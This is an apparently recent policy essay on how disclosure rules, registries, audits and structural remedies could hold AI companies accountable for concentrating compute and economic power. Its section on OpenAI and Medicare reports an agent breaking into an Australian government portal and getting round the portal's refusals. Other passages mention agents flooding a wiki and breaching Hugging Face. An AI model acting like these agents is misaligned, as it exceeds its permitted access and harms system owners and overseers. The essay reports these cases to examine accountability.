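The companion bill, S.5054, would reveal more about who has compute, although Warner presents it as a way to protect communities from the costs of data centres. It would cover every data centre with a power demand of 25 MW or more, whether or not it is used for AI. That is roughly enough power for 20,000 H100s, so the bill would cover smaller sites than the 2024 rule. New sites would submit estimates at least 180 days before opening, and existing ones would report within 180 days of the law's passage. Both would then report every year, and the government would publish the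 results.

The reports would help to answer a question that satellite images leave open, which is how hard a data centre is working. Suppose a site reports that it used 1.75 million megawatt-hours in a year, and that its power usage effectiveness (total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches the computing equipment) was 1.25. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so its computing equipment drew an average of

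1,750,000 / (8,760 × 1.25) ≈ 160 MW

That is enough to run the equivalent of about 189,000 H100s all year with chips like those in Colossus 2, but only about 77,000 with chips like those at Huawei's Horinger site. S.5054 would not require owners to disclose which chips they had or who was renting them, so readers would still have to find that out elsewhere.

The bill would void any confidentiality clause that prevented these disclosures. It is unclear who would enforce the bill. A summary in *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, says that the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency could fine companies. But King & Spalding finds that the draft names no federal enforcer, although states could choose to collect the reports and impose fines.

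S.5054 would also withdraw a tax break from AI data centres that lack a green-building certificate. A building would count as an AI data centre if at least 20% of it were used for AI, but the bill doesn't specify how to measure that share. If Congress chose computing capacity rather than floor space, owners would have to start recording how much of their compute they used for AI.

Another bill in the package, the AI AGENT Act, would create a federal registry of trustworthy AI agents and require agents to show websites that they were authorised to act for someone. This could make an individual agent easier to trace, but it would not show the total that thousands of agents had bought for one company.

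None of these bills has become law. S.5061 went to the Senate Commerce Committee (PolicySoup, *S. 5061 (119th)*, 2026) and had no co-sponsors in August (AIP, *Secure AI Development Act of 2026*, 2026). Warner planned in September to ask the Senate to pass a bill requiring safety tests before release (Belmore, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*, 2026). He and two other Democrats also introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act (PYMNTS, *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*). Bills that don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, though Warner or someone else could reintroduce them.

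### Competing bills, and the dispute over state laws

The main proposal in the House of Representatives is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. It would require developers to report incidents and undergo independent audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a developer's internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which would give officials a reason to find out what models developers were using internally.

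The bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her version would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new ones with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. Anthropic already publishes an index of its own research automation, and a law could require every developer to publish a comparable figure.

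The original FRONTIER Act could also remove disclosure duties that already exist. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the Act would bar states from setting their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. Published safety plans and incident reports are central to California's and New York's laws, so the Act could override much of both. Trahan's version would leave stricter state laws in force. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that a Senate draft would override state AI laws, as the original Act would, and give the federal government power to block unsafe models.

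Industry representatives want a single national standard because conflicting state rules are expensive to follow, particularly for small companies. The states reply that Congress has not acted. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a state bill with the same 10^26 threshold, but it failed this year after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. According to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Fiefia plans to reintroduce it.

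AP reported on 4 December that Congress still had no consensus on what a final law should contain or whether it should override state rules. Democrats will control both chambers from January. They will have 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate, fewer than the 60 votes usually needed to end debate and the 67 needed to override a veto, so a disclosure law would need Republican support.

In Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'*, Warner makes the more basic complaint that much of one bipartisan rival bill concerns disclosure after an incident, when it may be too late. His argument applies even more strongly to economic control, because a company could gain it gradually without causing a reportable incident.

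### A registry of models

Registries would collect information before anything had gone wrong. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each country keep a central database of frontier models. Developers would register a model before releasing it to the public and check the entry twice a year. They would state the model's size, the amount of compute used to train it, the general type of hardware, the data sources and the safety test results.

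The proposal doesn't involve licences, so a government could not refuse to register a model. To enforce it, McKernon and colleagues propose fining developers a percentage of yearly turnover and requiring businesses to check that any frontier model they use is registered. The second measure is clever because customers would help to enforce the rules, but it would not affect a developer that used its model only internally. Much of the registry would also be confidential.

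No country had adopted the full proposal when McKernon and colleagues published it, though they found some early steps towards registries. S.5061 would create a simpler version in the United States.

McKernon and colleagues compare their proposed model registry to registries for medicines, nuclear materials and chemicals. The chemicals registry would be a better guide for anyone worried about concentration, because registration depends on quantity. In the EU, a company must register a substance if it makes or imports more than one tonne of it a year. A model registry would have one entry for a model whether it ran on a hundred chips or a million, so it could identify the developer without showing how much of the economy the model was running.

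### Would the filings reveal a company taking control?

Suppose Apex, the fictional company, raised its share of American AI compute from 10% to 40% in two years. It rented the new capacity from five cloud companies and used it for a model it never released. The model designed products and ran factories owned by joint ventures.

Under today's laws, Apex would send California a confidential summary of any catastrophic risks from its internal use of the model. The EU might receive nothing, since the model was not for sale there and the data centres were in the United States. If S.5054 passed, anyone could see that several data centres were using far more electricity, but the reports would not have to mention Apex. The proposed 2024 rule would have identified the owners of the large clusters. It might also have identified Apex, but the proposal did not settle whether renting a cluster counted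 as coming into possession of it.

So a reader of all the public filings could tell that American computing capacity was growing quickly, and could not tell that one company was using 40% of it. The factories would be even harder to connect to Apex. These are the main facts that the reader would need and that none of the laws or bills above would provide in full:

| Missing fact | Closest source | What it leaves out |
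|---|---|---|
| How much compute each company controls, including what it rents | The abandoned 2024 rule | Smaller clusters, and possibly rented ones |
| Who rents each data centre, and for how long | Stock-market filings | Most deals by private companies |
| How a developer divides its compute between customers and its own use | Anthropic's voluntary figures | Everything except research, and other developers |
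| How much of a company's work AI does | Trahan's version of the FRONTIER Act | Work other than building AI |
| What automated factories produce, and who controls the output | Industry statistics and company registers | Individual companies' output, and control through contracts |

The first two facts are probably the easiest to collect, because companies already keep the relevant invoices and contracts. The others would require new definitions. For example, a developer could count a model's work for a subsidiary as either internal use or a sale, and the choice might greatly change its reported share.

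The public has so far learned more about who controls compute from disclosures under laws written for other purposes than from those under AI laws. The best examples are the stock-market filings in which SpaceX listed its chips and Anthropic listed its computing contracts.

Export controls have produced similar detail about foreign buyers. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues, licensing records that a House committee chair released in November showed that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 AI chips for Chinese companies by May, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None of the rules above requires Microsoft or Google to report how many AI chips it buys in the United States.

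However, a licence only permits a purchase, and none of those chips had been shipped by May. A licence also can't show who will use a chip after the sale. Chinese developers could rent restricted chips in data centres outside China, and Commerce did not issue an interim rule to address this until November 2026.

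## What would turn disclosure into accountability?

If a filing showed one company using 40% of American AI compute, somebody would still have to notice the figure, question the company about it, and be able to act if the answer was unsatisfactory. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a regulator. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

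For Bovens, being held to account differs from volunteering information because it carries the possibility of consequences, even if the forum never imposes them. These can include fines, but a minister may also have to resign, a company may lose its reputation, or the forum may veto a decision. One body can judge and another can punish. Audit offices, for example, usually can't force a government agency to do anything, but they report to parliaments that can.

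A disclosure rule can fail at any of these steps. The information may not reach anyone who can understand it. The reader may understand it but have no authority to act. Under Senator Warner's bill on AI models, for example, the NSA could give a developer guidance but could not block a release. Or the reader may only be able to impose a fine too small to matter to the company.

A fine deters a company from hiding something only if

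p × F > G

where p is the chance of getting caught, F is the fine and G is what the company gains by hiding it. New York's maximum for repeat violations is $3 million, while the EU's maximum of 3% of turnover would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. Suppose these fines applied to hiding a large cluster, and the chance of getting caught was one in five. The expected cost would be $600,000 in New York and $120 million in the EU, so a company that stood to gain $50 million would take the risk in New York but not in the EU. No fine would be large enough if the company expected to become so powerful that nobody could collect it.

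Bovens describes accountability as retrospective, because the actor explains what it has already done. Expecting to have to explain themselves can make actors behave better, but only if they think the forum will still have power over them later. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes a description by Olsen (2015) that includes "building and applying capabilities for sanctioning inappropriate conduct". A government that waited to build those capabilities until one company dominated the economy might be too late.

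Whom the forum serves also matters. Bovens traces accountability back to 1085, when William I of England made landholders account for everything they owned. The resulting Domesday Books helped him govern. Accountability came to mean that the authorities answer to citizens only much later. A compute registry that only the government could read would be closer to the Domesday Books than to this modern idea.

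### What happened when mining companies repeated public data

In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Inspectors had cited the mine for more than 600 safety violations in the previous 18 months, according to State of the Planet, a Columbia University news site. The Mine Safety and Health Administration had been publishing its inspection records online for a decade, and it could fine mines or close them, but the consequences for the mine were evidently too weak.

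Congress responded with an unusual disclosure rule in the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about banks. The rule made companies that report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) include their mines' serious safety citations in their financial reports, and file a separate notice within four business days if an inspector found an imminent danger. Breaking the rule carries the same penalties as breaking the Securities Exchange Act, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §78m–2*.

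The records were already online, so the rule is a test of whether it matters how and where the public receives information. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared changes after 2010 at mines belonging to the 151 affected companies with changes at mines whose owners don't report to the SEC, so anything that affected both groups equally would cancel out. Relative to the other mines, citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% and injuries by 13%. The decline in coal miners' productivity cost the affected companies about 0.9% of revenue.

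The main weakness of this method is that the two groups might have diverged anyway, perhaps because public anger after the disaster fell mostly on large listed companies. Christensen and colleagues found no significant difference in the groups' trends between 2000 and mid-2010. Both groups had also responded similarly to a 2006 safety law, which followed earlier disasters but applied to every mine. These checks can't rule out every other explanation, but they make the result fairly convincing.

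Investors were probably part of the reason. When a company filed notice of an imminent danger order, its shares lost an average of 0.41%, or $41 million for a company worth $10 billion. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much after such a filing as when the order appeared only on the safety agency's website. Few people visited that website, and it listed violations by mine, so investors had to work out who owned each mine and add up each company's violations.

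Christensen and colleagues, citing a 2007 work by Fung, Graham and Weil, see the rule as part of a wider trend in which lawmakers require disclosure and rely on the market to punish bad conduct. This works only if people dislike what they learn and can act on it. For example, a diner who sees a restaurant's poor hygiene score can eat elsewhere.

Accountability also requires figures that the company can't easily adjust. The US Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of toxic emissions, relies heavily on factories' own reports, so a fall in its totals may partly reflect changes in how factories estimate their emissions. The mine citations are better evidence of what companies actually did because government inspectors write them.

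### Would it work on a handful of very powerful companies?

Some of this carries over well to AI. Public information about AI infrastructure today resembles the old mine database, with satellite estimates for one site, a permit for another and a rental contract for a third. If each company had to publish its total compute, including what it rents, the public would no longer have to work out the total from these scattered records. For publicly traded companies, the SEC already has the forms and penalties needed.

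Investors are unlikely to punish a company whose disclosures show that its power has grown. They may sell shares in a mining company with a bad safety record because accidents lead to fines and closures, or because they don't want to profit from injuries. But if a filing showed that a company's share of national compute had risen from 10% to 40%, many investors would want to invest more in it. The market would then reward the conduct that the disclosure rule was meant to restrain. Customers might dislike a supplier's growing power, but they could not easily punish the supplier if they had no alternative.

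Each mining injury is a separate event, so preventing 13% of them is worthwhile even if the rest still happen. But if disclosure persuaded seven of eight AI companies to hold back and the eighth took control of the economy, the rule would have failed. There are also too few AI companies to repeat the comparison that makes the mining evidence persuasive.

To create accountability, disclosure would need a reader whose interests differ from the shareholders' and who can impose consequences directly. For disclosures about a company's share of compute, that reader would most naturally be a competition authority or a legislature.

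### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine for an internal test broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The case shows how disclosure works when nobody has a legal duty to report. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of what followed from emails tabled in the Australian parliament.

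| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | What went wrong, or right |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and reads non-public files | Services Australia, which runs Medicare, doesn't notice |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after searching old test and training runs | OpenAI has no duty to report it and waits four weeks |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | Nobody with authority receives the message |
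| 11–15 September | Staff find the email after almost 36 hours and confirm the weakness four days later | The reader is slow |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of it | The warning takes nine days to travel within the government |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer answers questions from a parliamentary committee | A forum questions the company in public |
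| 10 November | The government announces plans for a regulator and compulsory reporting | The plans are for future incidents, not this one |

The damage was small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records. The 83 days between the breach and the email are more worrying, because neither side knew about the breach for about the first 54. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI strategy chief Jason Kwon agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" if the company had not sent the email.

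OpenAI attributed the remaining four weeks to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had been trying to find a standard for "our voluntary actions", according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Australia's deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, so OpenAI had an obvious chance to tell the government sooner.

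In the same weeks, OpenAI was criticised for staying silent about another incident. On 4 September, outside researchers published evidence that its agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a disused German wiki. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed this publicly and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that OpenAI spoke only after a Reuters story and said the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment (unintended behaviour by AI). By then, its security team had known about the Medicare breach for at least three weeks.

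Altman declined to attend the public questioning, but Kwon apologised and said OpenAI would now notify victims immediately, even with partial information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. KBC reports that OpenAI had told New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. Bovens counts bad publicity as a consequence, and here it seems to have changed the company's conduct without any formal penalty. But OpenAI wanted the Australian government's goodwill, and a company that no longer needed it would have less reason to apologise.

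Head Topics reports that OpenAI was not expected to face any penalty for the breach, and that Australia's federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says a bill due in 2027 will let the planned regulator impose significant penalties and evaluate models independently.

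Mandatory reporting is less certain than the announcement suggested. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it was among the review's 18 recommendations. But the recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that this wording creates no duty and sets no start date. The government has also not published the review's findings, so the public can't judge how well government agencies performed.

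According to Head Topics, companies that report promptly will probably receive some protection from penalties. That is sensible if regulators rarely discover incidents themselves. Services Australia had missed the breach, so a law that punished OpenAI for it, with no way to detect unreported breaches, would have given the company a reason not to report it.

This case is about reporting an accident, and nothing suggests that OpenAI was trying to gain power. A company seeking power would be harder to hold to account. The Medicare breach had a victim, an identifiable date and traces in OpenAI's records. If a company quietly moved half of its compute from customers to its own businesses, there would be no break-in to investigate and no obvious person to notify. The company would also have a stronger motive for secrecy than avoiding embarrassment.

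### Audits and evaluators inside companies

Independent auditors could improve the odds of catching a false declaration, but they might have struggled to find the Medicare breach. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day, and using about 7,000 dedicated chips, to search its records for similar incidents. Few regulators could afford to repeat that search, and checking a small sample would probably miss something so rare. If one run in a million contained an intrusion, an auditor who read 10,000 random runs would have about a 1% chance of finding one.

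Sampling works much better for economic control, because the important figures are totals. If 60% of 1,000 chip-hours drawn at random from a company's records went to internal work, the true share would very probably be between 57% and 63%. The records would have to be complete, but an auditor could check them against electricity use and the number of chips. A modest team could therefore audit how a company divides its compute, even if it could never read everything the company's agents did.

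In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Evaluators who stay on site could see models before release and notice changes that an annual audit would miss. They could also ask follow-up questions, which an official reading a form usually can't do.

How much an outside review achieves depends on who sets its terms. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to investigate. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI decided the scope. The review covered roughly the week of the breach and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Anthropic's redactions also limited what readers could check in METR's later review.

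An evaluator also has no power to impose consequences. Bovens's example of audit offices suggests fixing this by having evaluators report to a regulator or legislature as well as to the company. They would be more independent if the company had to give public reasons for dismissing them, and if they could publish a list of what it had refused to show them, so that readers would at least know where to be suspicious. Evaluators hired to look for dangerous behaviour would also need explicit permission to examine business uses, since a safe model could still be running most of an industry.

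### Whistleblowers when there are fewer witnesses

Some OpenAI employees knew about the Medicare breach at least four weeks before the Australian government did. Whistleblower protection might have shortened that gap by letting one of them tell an official without risking dismissal or a lawsuit. Whistleblowers can also expose matters that an auditor would not think to ask about.

Whistleblower protection is less useful if it covers only reports of illegal conduct, because most steps by which a company gains economic control are lawful, including renting more compute, buying a supplier or keeping a model for internal use. If the law required companies to declare these steps, a false declaration would be illegal and an employee could report it. Such reports would make the disclosure requirement easier to enforce.

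Automation weakens whistleblowing as a safeguard. A company that uses 1,000 people to manage its investments has 1,000 potential witnesses, but if AI agents do the work under five managers, it has only five. Those five would probably be well paid and loyal, and anyone investigating a leak could quickly work out which of them had talked. A company could therefore become harder to inspect even if it made nothing more secret.

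### Equal access and separate ownership

Regulators can also limit how a company uses its control over something others depend on. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that regulation such as the EU's AI Act focuses on particular uses of AI and gives less attention to control of infrastructure. Regulators could address that control by requiring the owner of an essential input, such as compute or a uniquely capable model, to offer competitors access on the same terms as its own businesses.

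When a company charges itself, the money stays within the company, so charging everyone the same price can still favor its own businesses. Suppose a developer charges $10 million a year for a model that costs $1 million to run, and a firm can use the model to do design work worth $9 million. An independent design firm would lose $1 million. The developer's own design business would show the same loss in its accounts, but its parent company would receive the $10 million payment, so the group as a whole would make $8 million. Only the developer could stay in business as a designer, even though both design businesses pay the same price.

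A regulator could cap the price, but would then have to decide what a unique model is worth. The alternative is to bar the developer from owning design businesses, so that it would have to charge less than $9 million to get any of them as customers.

The same reasoning applies one layer down, to separating infrastructure from model development. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute and also develops frontier models. If its data centres and Google DeepMind had different owners, the data-centre company would have less reason to favour DeepMind over Anthropic. It would also send DeepMind real bills, and regulators could learn how much compute DeepMind used as they would for any other customer. This would fill a gap in reporting through cloud providers.

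Separation would leave the infrastructure just as concentrated. The new data-centre company would own as many chips as Google does now, and every developer would still need chips made by TSMC. A long contract could also recreate much of the old relationship. If DeepMind rented most of the new company's chips for 15 years, with the right to renew, a rival would be no better off.

### Selling any model that a company uses itself

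Keeping several AI companies at about the same level could stop any one of them from becoming too powerful. Cotra thinks this would be hard to engineer, and that a tighter race would leave companies less time to make their systems safe. She is more interested in two rules, one of which would require AI companies to let anyone buy any model they use internally.

This would prevent a company from keeping its best AI for its own businesses. Thousands of customers would also test each model and notice what it could do, so they would be better able to judge the developer's disclosures, and the developer would find it much harder to hide a large jump in capability.

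Safety is the most serious objection to a duty to sell to anyone. According to Information Age, the agent that entered the Medicare portal was an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models. Few people would want such a model on general sale. The duty would also have conflicted with the US government's restrictions of June 2026. These limited new models from Anthropic and OpenAI to approved partners, according to the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *US Government Restricts Release of Advanced AI Models Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026).

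There are two ways to deal with this, and both change the proposal. The law could exempt dangerous models, but these may be the most powerful ones, so the exemption would protect the advantage that Cotra wants to remove. Or the law could forbid companies to use models internally if they are too dangerous to sell. That would close the gap but also stop companies from using their best models for safety research. A compromise would be to sell such models only to vetted customers, including competitors, with the same safeguards that apply to the developer's own staff.

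A developer might need a month to prepare an internal model for sale. If AI was speeding up research by then, even a month's head start could be a large advantage. The rule would therefore have to count from the day staff begin using a model for real work, and somebody would have to verify that date.

Even if a developer sold its models immediately, customers would not be on an equal footing, because they would have less compute. A company with 600,000 H100s available for internal work could run far more copies of a model than a customer who could afford 1,000. Cotra's rule would narrow the gap in how capable each company's AI is, but it would do less to narrow the gap in how much work each company can get done, which may matter more for control of production.

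### Training models to obey the law

Cotra also proposes that companies train their models to obey the law rather than the company. They would need internal controls to stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly training a model to do otherwise.

The proposal would help more against coups than against lawful economic control. A law-abiding model could refuse to help overthrow a government but still design products, negotiate contracts and buy up farmland until its owner dominated the economy. The model's obedience to the law would make little difference unless the law forbade or limited those activities.

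Obeying the law is also harder than it sounds. ITPro reports that Australia prohibits computer intrusions, yet the government set up a task force to consider, among other things, whether the Medicare breach was a crime. Head Topics later reported that the agent had broken no current law. A model that works in many countries would face such questions constantly, often with less time and information than the officials had. It would also have to know what to do when two countries' laws conflict, or when a government changes the law to keep itself in power.

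Developers may not be able to train this behaviour reliably either. When the Medicare portal refused the agent's requests, the agent found a way around it. OpenAI says it did not intend this. Training that works in ordinary tests may fail when a model meets an obstacle that nobody anticipated.

Still, a model that mostly obeyed the law could strengthen disclosure rules. In a highly automated company, AI systems would prepare the accounts, the compute reports and the answers to regulators. If those systems refused to falsify a filing, they would replace some of the human witnesses that automation had removed. The chief executive could hire people to write a false report, but they would have to make it match the AI systems' records.

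Cotra says that an outside party would have to verify compliance with both rules. For the sales rule, the verifier would need a list of every model in internal use and the date each came into use. For the training rule, the verifier would have to see the training data and instructions, know who had been able to change them, and confirm that the company was running the same model it had submitted for inspection. Testing the finished model would not be enough, because a secret loyalty might not show up in the tests.

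## What does accountability cost in speed, money and secrecy?

Verifying compliance with either of Cotra's rules would require a developer to pay staff to prepare the evidence and auditors to check it. The developer might also have to wait for the results, and it would have to show outsiders secrets that they could leak. If a regulator went further and broke up the company, the parts might lose some of the advantages of scale.

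Some accountability measures cost far more than others. A report on computing clusters would cost a large company almost nothing, while a six-month delay to one large data centre could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Staff and audit fees

The US Commerce Department estimated that its abandoned 2024 reporting rule would take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or about two months of one person's work. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, reports that the US Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations called this far too low. These groups lobby for businesses that don't want to file such reports, but official paperwork estimates do have a poor record. In 2018, Congress's audit office found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

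Rinehart works for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation. He asked three chatbots to estimate the hours as if they were compliance officers. Their answers for the first year ranged from 280 to 1,140, and he suggests that governments systematically underestimate the burden. But the chatbots had no records of what companies spend, and two of the three came within a fifth of the official figure.

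He used the same method in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025) to argue against an earlier version of the RAISE Act, and estimated 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year. At $150 an hour, the highest estimate comes to only about $420,000.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) loosely estimate that an audit lasting a few weeks to a few months costs $300,000 to $600,000, a deeper one $1 million or more, and continuous access several million dollars a year. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that test AI systems, so they have an interest in more auditing but also know what it involves.

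In the cheapest kind of audit, the auditor mostly relies on what the company says it is running. The next level includes records of how the company allocates its compute, which a competition authority could use to answer many of its questions if the company were honest. Only the most expensive levels of audit could rule out large undisclosed training runs, and Brundage and colleagues thought in January 2026 that those levels were not yet feasible.

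Estimates of the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act seem to contradict each other. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a 2021 estimate that compliance could make up as much as 17% of the cost of an AI system. The paper proposes automating compliance, and a high cost for manual compliance supports its case. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) puts the cost at between 0.07% and 1.34% of the investment in a general-purpose model. The Future Society was campaigning for stricter rules, which a low estimate supports, and it analysed a draft of the Act. However, some of its assumptions raise its figures, such as San Francisco salaries and a failed first evaluation.

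Much of the gap could come from differences in the size of the systems. A compliance bill of €400,000 would be 17% of the cost of a €2.4 million system and 0.02% of the cost of a €2 billion one. In The Future Society's figures, compliance costs rise from about €0.8 million for the smallest model to €1.4 million for the largest, while investment rises from €61 million to €2 billion.

A rule also adds little cost if companies already do what it requires. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the state AI rules that became law are modest and mirror industry practice. These rules are probably cheap to follow, but they may not make companies disclose much that they were unwilling to disclose before.

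### How a fixed cost favours incumbents

Suppose mandatory reporting and audits cost every developer $10 million a year, more than any of the estimates above for a single company. That is 2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue and about 0.015% for one with $65 billion. If each company keeps 20 cents of every extra dollar of sales after running costs, each must sell $50 million more to cover the expense. Sales would have to grow by a tenth at the smaller company and by less than a thousandth at the larger one. The larger company might reasonably support the rule because it would discourage new rivals.

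European privacy law provides some evidence that regulation can favour large companies. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU began enforcing on 25 May 2018, limits how businesses handle personal data. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied its effect on the vendors that supply websites with advertising, hosting and visitor statistics. They repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, through a connection that appeared to be in France, and recorded which vendors each site contacted.

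| Change from before enforcement | One week after | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of all vendors | −15% | Back to the earlier level |
| Concentration among all vendors | +17% | Back to the earlier level |
| Use of advertising vendors | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration among advertising vendors | +25.3% | +6.3% |

Websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and vendors owned by Google and Facebook gained the most share. The one-week figures are the most reliable, because little else could have changed so suddenly. The later ones are harder to interpret because websites had been adding vendors for years, and Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group to show what would have happened without the law. Regulators also didn't fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have gone back to their old vendors because they saw no penalty for it.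 A well-enforced law might have had a more lasting effect.

Besides adding administrative costs, the GDPR restricted the sharing of personal data, which many of these vendors depend on, and websites may have trusted large vendors to comply better. A duty to report compute wouldn't restrict what a small developer can sell, so it would probably harm competition less. But a bank choosing an AI supplier might still prefer a company with a larger legal department.

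Restrictive rules can also remove products. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites a working paper which found that the GDPR led about a third of the apps on Google's app store to leave. The two authors put themselves on opposite sides of the debate over regulating AI, which makes their account of regulatory costs more credible than most.

### What size thresholds change, and what they miss

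Legislators can remove most of this disadvantage by exempting small companies. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows, for example, that New York's law has the same $500 million revenue threshold as California's. A threshold can even help challengers, since only their largest competitors pay. But costs jump at the threshold. If complying cost $10 million, a developer that grew from $499 million to $501 million would take on that whole cost for $2 million in extra revenue. Phasing in the duties as revenue grows would avoid this.

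*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what officials can measure. Revenue is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to economic power in the case that matters most here, where a developer is funded by investors, keeps its best model for its own use and sells almost nothing. Such a developer would fall below a revenue threshold.

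Thresholds for training compute have different gaps:

- **Small models.** A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique known as distillation. The small model may be very capable even though it took little compute. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) notes that an earlier version of New York's law covered such models explicitly.
- **Counting.** *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) criticises an industry group's guidelines for letting developers leave out work that they later discard. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations on its final model and 4 × 10^25 on abandoned versions would be above a threshold of 10^26 by one method and below it by the other.
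- **Falling prices.** O'Keefe and Frazier note that 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million in 2023. As compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will reach companies that are less able to pay for compliance.

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan suggested another approach. Regulation would apply to a company once its total yearly spending on compute or AI research passed a set level. This suits concerns about economic power better because it would include a developer with huge clusters and no customers. The law would have to count affiliated companies' spending together, or a developer could stay below the threshold by splitting into separate legal entities.

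### Delay, and the case for building fast

Paperwork can cost much less than the delay it causes. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a 2014 US government report on the environmental impact statements that federal agencies must prepare before major projects. A statement cost between $250,000 and $2 million and took an average of 1,675 days, or more than four and a half years.

Delaying an AI data centre for even a fraction of that time would be expensive. If investors expect 10% a year, leaving a finished $10 billion site idle for six months costs them $500 million, as much as 50 years of the $10 million duty. Its chips would also be closer to obsolescence when it opened. A report that the owner can file during construction avoids these losses. For example, an owner that planned ahead could file the estimates required by Senator Warner's data-centre bill without delaying the opening.

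Slower building would also hurt the public, because more data centres mean more compute for sale and lower prices. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, argues that competition may pass most of the economic value of frontier AI to its users. It warns that overly strict rules in the UK could deny people there the benefits without greatly reducing global risks, but also that doing nothing could leave them with few defences against harm.

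For anyone worried about concentrated power, the strongest reason for speed is that if a democracy slowed its AI developers down and an autocracy didn't, people who answer to nobody might end up controlling the most capable AI. O'Keefe and Frazier report that many commentators fear the United States could lose its lead to China this way, but point out that China regulates its own AI industry too.

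How much a rule shortens a lead depends on what it delays. The 21 days of government testing in Warner's bill on AI models would be nearly a quarter of a three-month lead. However, the bill would delay only commercial release, and the developer could use the model for its own research in the meantime. The country would therefore keep most of its research lead, but so would the company, while customers and smaller competitors would have to wait.

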